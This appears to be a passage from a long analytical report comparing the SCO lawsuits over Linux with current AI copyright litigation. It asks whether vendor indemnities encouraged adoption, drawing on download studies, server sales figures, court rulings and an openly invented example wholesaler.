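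Wen also looked at all the applications that ran only on Linux, including those for hobbyists, and found that their downloads did not fall significantly more than those of other projects. This makes the deterrent effect more believable, because businesses had more to lose from a lawsuit and SCO was threatening them in particular from May 2003.

The researchers found a similar pattern after FireStar and DataTern, two software firms, sued Red Hat over a patent in June 2006. Downloads fell 13% more for projects that used the disputed technique than for other projects, and 16% to 17% more for projects built for JBoss, the Red Hat product in the case. Finding this pattern after a second lawsuit with a different claimant makes it less likely that the SCO result was a coincidence.

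### Why the study can't show that indemnity works

HP's promise took effect on 1 October 2003, two months after the study's data ended, so the study measures how much the lawsuit put people off when no major Linux seller offered an indemnity. Wen wrote that the results suggest the "potential value" of indemnity and warranty programmes, but the study did not test whether they worked. Evidence that they did would have to show that downloads or purchases recovered among companies that had such a promise but not among similar companies that didn't.

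*The Impact of Intellectual Property Enforcement on Open Source Software Adoption* (Wen, Forman and Graham, 2010), an earlier version of the study, gave two reasons why the lawsuit put people off. Users might fear being sued, or might fear having to switch to other software if a court took Linux away. An indemnity deals only with the first fear. Wen, Forman and Graham expected the second to matter for business applications that ran only on Linux, which would be useless without it. Downloads of those applications fell by 34%, more than twice as much as for kernel projects. If they were right about the cause, an indemnity would have done less to prevent the larger drop.

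The study and the sales figures can be reconciled. The study compares Linux projects with other projects, while the sales figures record what companies bought, with no comparison group. Suppose Linux server sales would have grown 60% without the lawsuit. If 12% of buyers, the share in the Evans Data survey who expected an effect, had halved their purchases, total sales would have been 6% lower. Sales would still have grown about 50%, and the loss would not have been visible from the trend alone.

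Free downloads are also easier to give up than servers. A company that was nervous about SCO could stop trying out new Linux tools and keep buying machines for its website. Weiss had given Gartner's clients similar advice, telling them to separate their harmless uses of Linux from the demanding ones. So the study probably overstates the effect on server sales, though the surveys suggest there was some effect.

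### HP against IBM

HP and IBM were the two largest sellers of Linux servers. HP offered an indemnity and IBM refused to. If the indemnity won many customers, HP's Linux server sales should have grown faster than IBM's after 1 October 2003, the start date reported in Datamation.

HP's and IBM's Linux server revenue both grew by about 60% from 2002 to 2003, according to Gartner figures in ServerWatch's *Server Sales on the Rise* (2010). HP's rose from $581 million to $927 million, and IBM's from $345 million to $552 million. HP's promise covered only the last three months of 2003, so these figures mostly show growth from before the two companies' policies differed.

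IBM does not seem to have suffered afterwards. For the fourth quarter of 2004, IBM reported 49% growth in its Linux server revenue, while IDC estimated 35.6% growth for the whole market. IDC put IBM's share at 23.5% that quarter. If both growth figures are right, its share had been about 21.4% a year earlier, so IBM gained share during a year in which HP offered an indemnity and IBM didn't.

Gartner's figures are even better for IBM. In a sales document, IBM cited a Gartner ranking that put it first worldwide in Linux server revenue for the third quarter of 2004. Gartner also ranked it first over the year to mid-2005, according to slides by IBM (2006). HP had sold 68% more than IBM in 2003, so if those rankings are right, HP lost a large lead while its indemnity was in force. However, IBM chose which figures to quote, and IDC still ranked HP ahead of IBM.

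IDC estimated that HP led IBM in the Linux server market by 26.9% to 20.5% in the third quarter of 2004 and by 26% to 23.5% in the fourth. PenguinCandidate's *Under a Big Blue Shadow* quotes a magazine article that put HP's lead at nearly eight percentage points in the next set of figures. HP's lead may have narrowed in the fourth quarter for seasonal reasons, because IBM tends to sell more at the end of the year. IBM's share of all server revenue was 37.9% in the last quarter of 2003, compared with 31.6% over the whole year. In 2005 HP could say it had led the Linux server market for 29 quarters in a row, but about 23 of those came before its indemnity.

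The comparison has other problems. Many of IBM's customers could get an indemnity from Novell by choosing SUSE, so they were less exposed than IBM's refusal suggests. IBM also sold mainframes, which HP did not. Boscov's, a department store chain, moved more than 40 systems onto Linux on its IBM mainframe because the machine had spare capacity. Customers like that would probably have chosen IBM whatever HP promised.

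HP's indemnity therefore did not produce a visible lead, but a modest effect could be hidden in these figures. HP's margin over IBM moved by several percentage points from quarter to quarter, and an indemnity that mattered to a few buyers would have changed it by less than that.

### AI buyers and open-weight models

The AI market has no clear equivalent of HP and IBM. The main American sellers all adopted indemnities within about four months in late 2023, while demand was rising quickly. Some also covered existing customers, who had bought without the promise. Companies that signed up in 2024 can't be compared with customers of a large American rival that offered no indemnity, because there wasn't one.

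Asking AI buyers how highly they rate indemnity does not show whether it speeds adoption. If every serious bidder offers indemnity, buyers may rank it near the bottom because it no longer helps them choose, even if they would reject a bidder without it. Buyers may also rate it highly because it sounds prudent and the answer commits them to nothing, then buy the cheaper product. DiDio's 45% had the same weakness, because her survey asked companies how important indemnity was and did not check what they bought.

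Open-weight models provide a better test, because companies that download one normally get no indemnity from its developer. Many companies use them anyway. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The examples included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

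The chairmen were warning about security, so they had reason to pick prominent adopters without counting the companies that stayed away. The three examples don't show how much weight the companies gave to copyright, but they do show that large companies with plenty to lose in court will sometimes go without a developer's indemnity when the product is good and the price is low.

Suppose Marlow Supply, the invented wholesaler, could save $100,000 a year by writing its catalogue with a downloaded model instead of a paid service. The lawsuit over its seven copied manuals would cost it $2.21 million. If the chance of such a lawsuit is 1% a year, the expected cost is $22,100, and Marlow comes out ahead without the indemnity. It might still pay for the service if losing $2.21 million would bankrupt it. At a 5% chance the expected cost rises to $110,500, and the indemnity becomes worth more than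 the saving. (The saving and both probabilities are invented.)

Wen and colleagues started from a similar idea, that companies adopt a technology when its benefits exceed its costs, and that a lawsuit discourages those for which the two are nearly equal. An indemnity should therefore matter most to companies that have modest savings and seriously fear being sued. Airbnb and DoorDash may save enough from cheaper models that the benefits far exceed the costs. The two might be nearly equal for a hospital that wants a model to draft leaflets.

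Some users of open-weight models buy indemnity from a vendor, as Red Hat's Granite subscribers do. Download counts would not distinguish these users from those with no indemnity. The counts would also miss companies whose software suppliers use open-weight models without telling them.

### What would settle the question

IBM's order records could help show whether indemnity speeds adoption, because IBM sold servers with both Red Hat and SUSE. Novell began to indemnify SUSE's enterprise customers in January 2004, while Red Hat offered only a replacement warranty until 2006. A researcher could check whether IBM's customers shifted towards SUSE after January 2004. The machine and the salesperson would be the same, so the comparison would avoid most of the differences between HP and IBM. Novell's purchase of SUSE would still complicate it, because a larger owner might have attracted customers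 anyway. If SUSE gained only as much as Red Hat lost, the indemnity moved customers between sellers, but if SUSE gained while Red Hat's sales kept their usual pace, it may have brought new companies to Linux.

The best study for AI would be a randomised trial. A cloud company could offer the same open-weight model at the same price to a few thousand businesses that don't yet use it, and include an indemnity for a random half. After a year it would compare how many businesses in each half had adopted the model and how much they had spent on it.

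If 20% of businesses adopted the model without an indemnity and 24% adopted it with one, researchers would need about 1,700 businesses in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. They would also want separate results for large companies, since those were the ones with indemnity policies in IDC's survey, and that would require even more businesses.

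The researchers would also have to ask what each adopter had used before. A company that switches from a rival's model to the indemnified one is a gain for the seller but doesn't increase AI adoption. To measure adoption, the trial would count only businesses that had not been using AI for the same work.

The result might depend on when the experiment took place. SCO's lawsuit gave companies a named claimant to worry about, and a promise of indemnity might have little effect in a year without such lawsuits and much more in the months after a publisher sues a vendor's customer. The cloud company could enroll new businesses every month and compare those that decided before such a lawsuit with those that decided after it.

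## How the SCO lawsuits ended, and whether indemnity mattered

SCO wrote to about 1,500 companies that ran Linux but sued only two Linux users, the carmaker DaimlerChrysler and the car-parts chain AutoZone. Its main cases were against IBM and Novell. In the Novell case, a jury interpreted a 1995 contract and found that SCO had never owned the copyrights behind its threats. None of the cases decided whether Linux contained Unix code.

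### The contract that decided who owned Unix

Novell sold its Unix business to the Santa Cruz Operation on 19 September 1995. The two firms amended the contract that December and again in October 1996, according to Filewrapper's *UNIX Copyrights Owned by SCO, not Novell* (2010). Five weeks after that article appeared, a jury found that Novell still owned the copyrights.

The original contract excluded from the sale "all copyrights and trademarks, except for the trademarks UNIX and UnixWare", as the National Law Review quotes it. The second amendment narrowed that exclusion so that it no longer covered copyrights Santa Cruz needed to exercise its rights under the deal. But nobody changed the separate list of what Novell was selling, which did not mention copyrights.

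SCO had a respectable argument, because it is odd to buy a software business without the copyrights. Novell said it had kept them to protect its 95% share of the royalties from older Unix licences, and that Santa Cruz needed only a licence to use the code. When SCO produced the second amendment in June 2003, Novell said it had no copy in its files and that the text appeared to support SCO. Novell therefore took a real risk when it began indemnifying customers seven months later, relying partly on its claim to Unix.

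At trial, former Santa Cruz executives testified that they had wanted the copyrights and assumed they were getting them. But Proskauer's *What Can We Learn from the SCO Litigations* (2010) recounts that at some point they had left the negotiations to the lawyers. Novell's outside lawyer, who drafted the contract, testified that the two sides had agreed Novell would keep the copyrights, and the judge found that testimony "particularly persuasive".

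The courts took more than seven years to reach a final answer. SCO sued Novell on 20 January 2004 for slander of title, which means falsely disputing someone's ownership in a way that costs them money. On 10 August 2007 Judge Dale Kimball ruled without a trial that Novell owned the copyrights. SCO filed for bankruptcy five weeks later, three days before a trial over how much licensing money it owed Novell.

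In August 2009 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed Kimball's ruling on ownership and sent the question to a jury. SCO still owed Novell more than $2.5 million in royalties, so the victory brought it no money, as Proskauer's *The Beat Goes On in SCO v. Novell* (2009) pointed out.

In March 2010 the jury unanimously found that the amended contract had not transferred the copyrights. SCO asked for a new trial, and Novell objected that SCO itself had insisted on putting that question to a jury. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah (2010) ruled for Novell on the remaining issues that June. The Tenth Circuit (2011) affirmed the verdict on 30 August 2011 and upheld a ruling that Novell could stop SCO from terminating Unix licences issued before the sale.

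Proskauer's *Novell Prevails in Long-Running Dispute over Ownership of UNIX Copyrights* (2011) explains that the verdict undercut SCO's campaign against users, which depended on owning the copyrights. No Linux seller's indemnity addressed who owned them. The indemnities covered who would pay if Linux infringed, and OSRM had priced its insurance after comparing the Linux kernel with Unix. That comparison could not have shown who owned Unix in 2003, because ownership depended on what two companies' negotiators had agreed eight years earlier. A seller defending a customer could have argued that SCO did not own the copyrights, but it would have needed the same witnesses as Novell and might have met a less sympathetic jury.

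### IBM and Red Hat

IBM had refused to indemnify its customers partly because it expected a court to settle the matter for everyone, but its own case never did. In June 2006 Magistrate Judge Brooke Wells barred SCO from relying on 187 of its claimed examples of misused material because SCO had not said precisely what IBM took. She compared SCO to a store officer who tells a suspected shoplifter "you know what you stole I'm not telling". That December the court cancelled the trial date so that the Novell case could finish first, and SCO's bankruptcy then put the case on hold until 2013.

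By March 2016 the district court had dismissed all of SCO's claims. On 30 October 2017 the Tenth Circuit revived one of them, for misappropriation, and upheld the other rulings (Justia, *SCO Group v. IBM*, 2017). Those included the district court's refusal to let SCO add a late copyright claim over code from Project Monterey, IBM's joint project with the Santa Cruz Operation. The revived claim was that IBM had stolen source code to strengthen "its own operating system" (Tenth Circuit, 2017), so after 14 years SCO's only surviving claim against IBM was not about Linux.

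SCO's bankruptcy estate settled with IBM in August 2021 for $14.25 million, as The Next Web's *The 28-year fight over who owns Linux is nearly over* (2026) reports. SCO had first asked for $1 billion and later for $5 billion, so the settlement was about 0.3% of its highest demand. In return, the estate gave up any claims against IBM and Red Hat, including future ones.

Red Hat sued SCO for a declaration that it had not infringed, but the case never reached trial. SCO asked the Delaware court to dismiss it in September 2003, arguing that Red Hat had no reason to fear a lawsuit. On 6 April 2004 Judge Sue Robinson refused to dismiss the case but put it on hold until the IBM case was over. She called it "a waste of judicial resources" for two courts to resolve the same issue, eWeek reported.

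She also told both sides to write to her every 90 days about progress in Utah. Groklaw's *Red Hat TIMELINE*, a list of the court filings, shows that they did so for more than three years. Within two weeks of the order, Red Hat asked her to reconsider, and she refused almost a year later. In October 2007, after SCO filed for bankruptcy, she closed the file but allowed Red Hat to ask her to reopen it.

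Red Hat's case was on hold pending IBM's, and IBM's was on hold pending Novell's. Customers who had hoped for early protection from their seller's lawsuit got none from either Red Hat's or IBM's.

### Xinuos

SCO sold almost all of its software business to Xinuos in January 2011 but kept its claims against IBM. Xinuos sued IBM and Red Hat on 31 March 2021. In its complaint, Xinuos argued that the Novell ruling covered only code written before the 1995 sale, that Xinuos owned the later code, and that IBM had taken some of it.

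Xinuos later dropped its claims against Red Hat, and Judge Cathy Seibel ruled for IBM in January 2024. On 10 August 2026 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, upheld that ruling because Xinuos had sued too late. The judges wrote that Xinuos knew by 2011 that IBM claimed a right to use the code, as Lidgett (2026) reported in *IBM Defeats Software Co. In Copyright Fight At 2nd Circ*. Even if Xinuos had three years from then to sue, it was about seven years late.

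In their order, as quoted by The Next Web, the judges called the case "a dispute over a license". Techzine's *A stale Unix case haunts IBM* (2026) reports that they treated it as a dispute about ownership, but the quotation is better evidence. IBM does not dispute that Xinuos owns the code or that IBM put it into its own products. IBM argues that it had the right to do so, and the judges did not decide whether it did.

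Xinuos reportedly plans to ask the full Second Circuit to rehear the case, though Techzine notes that the report cites no filing or public statement. The court very rarely grants such requests.

Xinuos has little to do with most Linux users, but if it had sued an HP customer over Linux, HP could have argued that it owed that customer nothing because its promise covered only claims by SCO.

### The two lawsuits against users

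SCO's lawsuit against DaimlerChrysler concerned a Unix licence that Chrysler bought from AT&T in 1988 for use on a Cray supercomputer. The licence let AT&T, and later SCO, ask once a year for a certified list of the machines running the software. SCO asked for this list in December 2003 and also asked the company to certify how it used Linux, which the licence did not mention. It addressed the letter to an office that Chrysler had left in the 1990s. SCO got no answer and sued in a Michigan state court on 3 March 2004 for breach of the licence.

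DaimlerChrysler then certified that it had not used the Unix software in more than seven years. In August the judge threw out everything except the complaint that the company had answered too slowly. That December the two sides agreed to end the case, on terms that would have made SCO pay some of DaimlerChrysler's legal fees if SCO brought the remaining claim again.

An indemnity for Linux would almost certainly not have helped. Novell's indemnity covered copyright claims, but SCO was suing over a contract. HP's depended on who was suing, but it was a promise to stand behind the Linux that HP supplied, and SCO's claim arose from a promise Chrysler had made to AT&T three years before Linux existed. No software seller would willingly insure its customers' old contracts with other firms.

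SCO sued AutoZone in federal court in Nevada in March 2004, alleging that AutoZone infringed SCO's Unix copyrights by running Linux. The vendor indemnities were meant to cover this kind of claim. HP would have fully covered a customer that had met its conditions, and Novell would have covered a qualifying customer up to its cap on damages.

Even then, the promise might not have covered the whole dispute. AutoZone had run its stores on SCO's OpenServer system before it moved to Linux, and SCO later accused it of copying OpenServer code during the move. Any such copying would have been done by the customer and would not have been a fault in the seller's product.

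The judge put the AutoZone case on hold in 2004 to wait for the others. In October 2009, before a jury had decided who owned Unix, SCO's bankruptcy trustee asked for approval of a settlement with AutoZone on confidential terms.

### Lehman Brothers

Most of the companies that SCO threatened never went to court, and one of them, the bank Lehman Brothers, left an unusually clear record of what it did instead. SCO wrote to the bank's chief executive, Richard Fuld, on 19 December 2003, setting out its claims over code in Linux. On 16 January 2004 it sent identical follow-up letters to Fuld and the bank's head of operations and technology. According to Tech Monitor, another recipient said the same letter asked for a meeting to avoid legal action.

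Lehman replied on 30 January that it had passed the matter to Red Hat, and asked SCO to send future letters there. Lehman bought Red Hat's enterprise product, eWeek reported, so it had at most a right to replacement code. It still acted much as an indemnified company would, by notifying its seller and declining to argue with the claimant.

This was sensible but did not protect Lehman, since SCO could still have sued it. It did help Red Hat, which filed the letters on 11 February to rebut SCO's statement to the Delaware court that its legal actions were against IBM, not Red Hat or its customers. That April, Judge Robinson refused to dismiss Red Hat's case, but she did not rule on whether the letters could be used.

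The law firm Wiggin and Dana had given similar advice in July 2003, when it told Linux users to reject SCO's licence until a court had at least provisionally backed one of SCO's claims (*Unix/Linux Dispute Broadens*, 2003). The firm also told users to preserve any indemnification rights they had, which cost almost nothing to do.

### What SCO earned from licences

SCO called its licensing business SCOsource, and The Register (2005) described the licence as a type of insurance in case SCO won. The table gives SCOsource's revenue for SCO's financial years, which ended on 31 October. The 2003 figure adds nine months of revenue from a filing by SCO Group (2004) to the last quarter's revenue from the company announcement reprinted in *Bad numbers but puzzling 'optimistic' outlook for SCO Group* (2004). The other figures come from SCO's annual report for 2006.

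| Financial year | Licensing revenue | Main payers |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $25.8 million | Microsoft and Sun |
| 2004 | $829,000 | Other licensees |
| 2005 | $166,000 | Other licensees |
| 2006 | $116,000 | Other licensees |

Microsoft and Sun were buying rights to Unix technology. Their first licences brought SCO a total of $8.3 million, though LWN could not determine how much each company paid. SCO took in another $10.3 million in the last quarter of 2003, and eWeek attributed the collapse in licensing revenue a year later largely to the absence of those two deals. In 2008 the Utah court found that SCO had no authority to make part of its agreement with Sun. It awarded Novell $2.5 million of the nearly $20 million it wanted, so SCO could keep most of the money.

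Revenue from everyone else over the next three years was $1.1 million. If it had all come from Linux users paying $699 a server, it would have covered about 1,600 servers, or 0.07% of the 2.4 million that SCO's chief executive, Darl McBride, had counted.

Few licensees were willing to be named. The web host EV1Servers signed in March 2004, and SCO's spokesman said the deal was worth seven figures. EV1Servers' chief executive, Robert Marsh, said the price was much lower, and later that month said he regretted the deal. SCO's accounts support his claim about the price, since all its licences together brought in less than $1 million that year.

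SCO's lawyer also named the software company Computer Associates, which denied buying protection for Linux. Computer Associates said it had received licences for UnixWare, one of SCO's Unix products, when it settled a dispute with SCO's largest shareholder and another firm, and that SCO had added the Linux protection itself.

The programme cost far more than it earned after 2003. SCO lost $20.8 million on it in 2004, according to InternetNews' *SCO Hands in Its Homework*, and agreed to pay its lawyers a flat $26 million for all past and future work. SCO told investors that licensing revenue was low partly because Novell's claim to the copyrights may have led customers to wait for a ruling. Moglen had predicted this in a paper that OSDL (2004) published three weeks after SCO sued Novell.

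### Did indemnity deter lawsuits?

Neither DaimlerChrysler nor AutoZone is known to have had an indemnity from HP or Novell. This is very weak evidence that SCO avoided customers whose vendors would fight, and against LWN's early guess that SCO might sue indemnified customers first. It is weak because SCO brought only one lawsuit over a user's copy of Linux.

Suppose 30% of the companies SCO might have sued had an indemnity (an invented figure). If SCO ignored indemnities, there was still a 70% chance that its one target would lack an indemnity. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that indemnities deterred SCO completely should therefore raise that estimate only to about 59%.

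SCO's choice of targets also has a simpler explanation. SCO had a contract or inside knowledge to use in each case, because DaimlerChrysler had a Unix licence that SCO could enforce and AutoZone had been SCO's own customer. Lehman had no promise of a legal defence and received three letters, but SCO did not sue it, so lacking an indemnity was evidently not enough to get a company sued.

The small number of lawsuits also weakens the case for Marlow Supply, the invented wholesaler, to buy licences. They would have cost $279,600 against the $3 million it stood to lose in court, so buying them made sense only if Marlow thought it had at least a 9.3% chance of being sued and losing. SCO wrote to about 1,500 companies and brought one Linux copyright case against a user. At that rate, Marlow's expected loss was $2,000 even if it was certain to lose any case. Nobody knew the rate in 2003, but in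 hindsight a user without an indemnity was right to ignore the letter.

### Did it prolong the fight or make SCO look stronger?

SCO said in 2003 that HP's promise to indemnify its Linux customers was pushing the Linux industry towards SCO's licensing programme. With the promise in force, SCO earned $20,000 from licences in the three months from November, enough to cover about 29 servers, and $11,000 in the next three months, enough for about 16. HP's indemnified customers had no reason to buy a licence, but most Linux users had no indemnity from HP, and they did not buy either. If HP's promise had made SCO's claims look valid, some of those users should have bought licences.

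The same figures are evidence against the claim that indemnity gave users the confidence to refuse SCO's demands. Most refused without it, on their lawyers' advice or because they expected Novell to win.

Novell's indemnity announcement at most brought forward the lawsuit that defeated SCO. The best evidence that indemnity prolonged the fight is the timing. Novell announced its indemnity on 13 January 2004 and published more than 30 letters it had exchanged with SCO. SCO said the same day that it was preparing to sue, and did so a week later. But it sued over Novell's claim to own the copyrights, which Novell had made publicly since May 2003, before it had an indemnity or owned SUSE.

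The fight lasted because SCO had money and the courts were slow. Microsoft and Sun supplied most of the $25.8 million in 2003, and investors put in another $10 million in November 2005, which SCO said would help it finish the litigation. HP was not a party to any of the main cases, so its indemnity promise did not give SCO another opponent in court.

### Did any seller pay?

Soon after the first indemnities, Tyler called it an open question whether anyone would ever need one. It is still unclear whether HP or Novell paid anything under its promise to Linux users. The lack of a well-known payout is weak evidence that they didn't, because a seller could have hired a lawyer to answer a customer's letter from SCO without anyone outside the two companies hearing about it. AutoZone's settlement was confidential, so outsiders do not know whether anyone paid or, if so, who.

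Large payouts would probably have become public. HP and Novell were listed companies that had to tell investors about serious losses, and a judgment against one of their customers would have been public too. HP's uncapped promise therefore probably cost it little beyond some legal fees. The promise was still not necessarily safe to make, since Novell needed a jury to establish that SCO did not own Unix.

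Novell's own defence is the clearest case of a seller spending money to defeat SCO's copyright claim, and Novell would have had to pay for it even if it had never indemnified a customer.

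## Whether AI copyright claims resemble SCO's

SCO's campaign against Linux users failed because SCO did not own Unix. Most of the authors, newspapers and record labels now suing AI companies do own the works they are suing over, so the courts have to decide whether the developers needed permission to use them. SCO threatened companies that merely ran Linux, while AI claimants have almost always sued the firms that train the models.

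### How the claims differ

SCO was a single claimant, and ownership of the copyrights depended on one 1995 contract. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of American litigation by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed 138 lawsuits as of 29 August 2026. Not all of them are claims by rights holders. The map includes Brave Software's suit against News Corp and several suits that appear to be by shareholders against executives such as Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Even if a third were of that kind, about 90 would remain. A developer that showed one newspaper didn't own the copyrights it sued over, as Novell did with SCO, would still face the other rights holders' claims.

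The AI cases also involve much more disputed material. SCO complained about particular pieces of code, though it was vague about which. The news publishers suing OpenAI assert copyright in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

In 2003 anyone could read the Linux source code, but SCO kept its evidence secret. In AI copyright disputes, the books and articles at issue are mostly public, while the developers keep their training data secret. Pamela Jones's argument that open methods protect users therefore doesn't apply to most models. A customer can't check what ChatGPT was trained on, and a claimant usually has to sue the developer to find out.

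Linux was also easier to repair than an AI model. Rosen thought programmers could replace any infringing code within weeks, because they could delete a file and write another. But training a model adjusts billions of numbers slightly for each passage of text, and developers have no reliable way to remove one book afterwards. They can train a new model without it, but for a large model that takes months and a lot of money.

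A cheaper fix is to stop the model from reproducing the work. Getty Images, a picture library, sued the developer Stability AI in London and then dropped its claim over the images the model produced. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, it did so partly because Stability agreed to block certain prompts. Such a block works much as Red Hat's replacement warranty did, but it doesn't address a claim that the training itself was unlawful. Developers often replace their models, so they could leave disputed works out of the next one, but a customer that had built its software on the old model would still have to move and test everything again.

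If a court ruled that developers needed permission to train on books, AI customers might have no safe alternative, because the ruling would threaten most rival models too. Linux users worried about SCO's claims could switch to Solaris or Windows, which SCO was not attacking.

The last difference is that everyone who ran a given version of the Linux kernel ran the same code, so one ruling about that code would have applied to all of them, whereas a model's output depends on the prompt. Whether Marlow Supply, the invented wholesaler, infringes a copyright with its catalogue depends on what its employee asked for, what the model produced and what Marlow printed. A publisher would have to prove infringement separately for each customer, but its proof could be much better than SCO's. SCO had to argue that running a program infringes copyright. A publisher whose manuals were copied into a catalogue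 doesn't need that argument, because printing someone else's text is ordinary infringement.

### Training and fair use in America

In the United States, most of these cases depend on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying (including whether it transforms the work into something new), the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. The table lists the main American cases and the leading British and German ones.

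| Claimant | Defendant | Main ruling so far | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors (*Bartz*) | Anthropic | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| Authors (*Kadrey*) | Meta | Fair use, on the evidence in that case | Trial due on other issues |
| Thomson Reuters | Ross Intelligence | Not fair use | Upheld on appeal |
| Newspapers and authors | OpenAI and Microsoft | None yet on fair use | Parties have asked for a ruling without a trial |
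| Getty Images | Stability AI | The model is not an infringing copy (UK) | On appeal |
| GEMA, a music rights society | OpenAI | The model contains copies of song lyrics (Germany) | On appeal |
| GEMA | Suno, a music generator | Training, model and output all infringed (Germany) | Not final |

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled, and another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement provides about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of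 copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case and that the judge rejected arguments that it was too small.

The sum of $3,000 per book is four times the $750 minimum for statutory damages and 2% of the $150,000 maximum. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion.

The authors gave up claims over what Anthropic had done with the listed books up to August 2025. They did not license future training, and they kept the right to sue over text that Claude produces. If Marlow's catalogue had contained text copied from one of those books, that book's author could still sue Marlow.

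Since Anthropic had won on training, the settlement mostly compensated rights holders for piracy. Customers took no part in the downloading, so it is hard to see how a rights holder could have brought the same claim against them. SCO, by contrast, claimed that each user's copy of Linux was a new infringement.

In *Kadrey*, authors sued Meta and lost in June 2025. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, reads the ruling as holding that training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because the authors' lawyers argued the case poorly. The two judges, who sat in the same federal court and ruled in the same month, each limited the decision to the evidence in the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Neither decision therefore gives a developer much protection from the next claimant.

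The first appeals ruling went against the AI company. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued its rival Ross Intelligence in 2020 for training a search engine on thousands of Westlaw's case summaries. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected Ross's fair use defence, as reported in Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross's product did not write anything new, and the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though lawyers expect other claimants to rely on the reasoning almost immediately.

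Ross shut down its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Thomson Reuters did not sue the lawyers who used the platform, but they lost it anyway. An indemnity would have paid them nothing, because nobody had made a claim against them. Wen, Forman and Graham wrote that Linux users feared the same kind of loss.

The largest pending case is against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued both companies that December. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use and related claims without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November. He had not ruled by mid-November. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from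 the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers argue that the companies copied the works without a licence to build competing products. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US government has sided with the developers, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose them to broad liability.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It told Judge Stein that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If he agreed, the developers would escape their biggest liability, but the claims over output, which are the ones customers can also face, would survive.

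### Britain and Germany

British and German courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled mostly for Stability AI. Getty had dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability was importing. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but found that the model was not one because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty did win a narrow trademark claim over early versions of the model that reproduced its watermark. Its copyright appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

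A week after the London ruling, a court in Munich decided the opposite about song lyrics in ChatGPT. It held that a model reproduces a text if a user can get the text back out, even with some intermediate steps. The same court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026 over six songs, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards some of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It also applied American fair use law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that Suno had infringed there too. The court has not settled what damages Suno might owe, according to the German music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

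Developers have done better in Hamburg. In December 2025 an appeals court there held that LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, could rely on European exceptions for text and data mining, and that those exceptions also apply to training AI. Rights holders can opt out of one of the exceptions, but the court required the opt-out to be machine-readable. The photographer who sued LAION has appealed to Germany's highest civil court.

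For business customers, the most important part of the Munich rulings is that the court held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in its output, even though users had typed the prompts, because OpenAI played a central role in creating them. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the European Union's highest court has since suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright. The opinion does not bind the court, but if the judges follow it, European rights holders will be able to pursue the developer easily and will have less reason to pursue the person who typed the prompt.

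### Suits against companies that only used AI

The closest parallel to SCO's lawsuit against AutoZone would be a rights holder suing a business for using an AI model that reproduced protected work without the business asking for it. None of the 138 suits on the August map clearly fits that description. Bloomberg, Apple and Salesforce are on the map, but they were sued for training their own models.

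The clearest example of a suit against a business user is *Alcon v. Tesla*. Alcon Entertainment, which produced the film *Blade Runner 2049*, sued Tesla in 2024 over an image that Tesla showed at the launch of its robotaxi. Alcon alleges that it had refused permission to use the film and that Tesla then used an AI image generator to imitate a scene from it. The case will also test a claim of false endorsement, according to the National Law Review. Such a claim is closer to trademark law than to copyright, and most AI sellers' indemnities exclude trademark claims.

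Francheska Pujols, a professional model, is suing the fashion retailer Rainbow USA in New York. She had licensed certain photographs and videos to the company, and alleges that it used AI to make new images of her in poses she never struck, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction* (2026). Her complaint is about her licence and her likeness.

German courts have decided two cases brought against AI users. In April 2026 the Düsseldorf appeals court dismissed a photographer's claim against someone who had used AI to make a new version of the photographer's picture of a dog underwater. The court found that the AI version took none of the creative elements that copyright protects. In August 2025 a Berlin court ruled for an actor against a YouTube creator whose video used an AI voice strikingly like the actor's.

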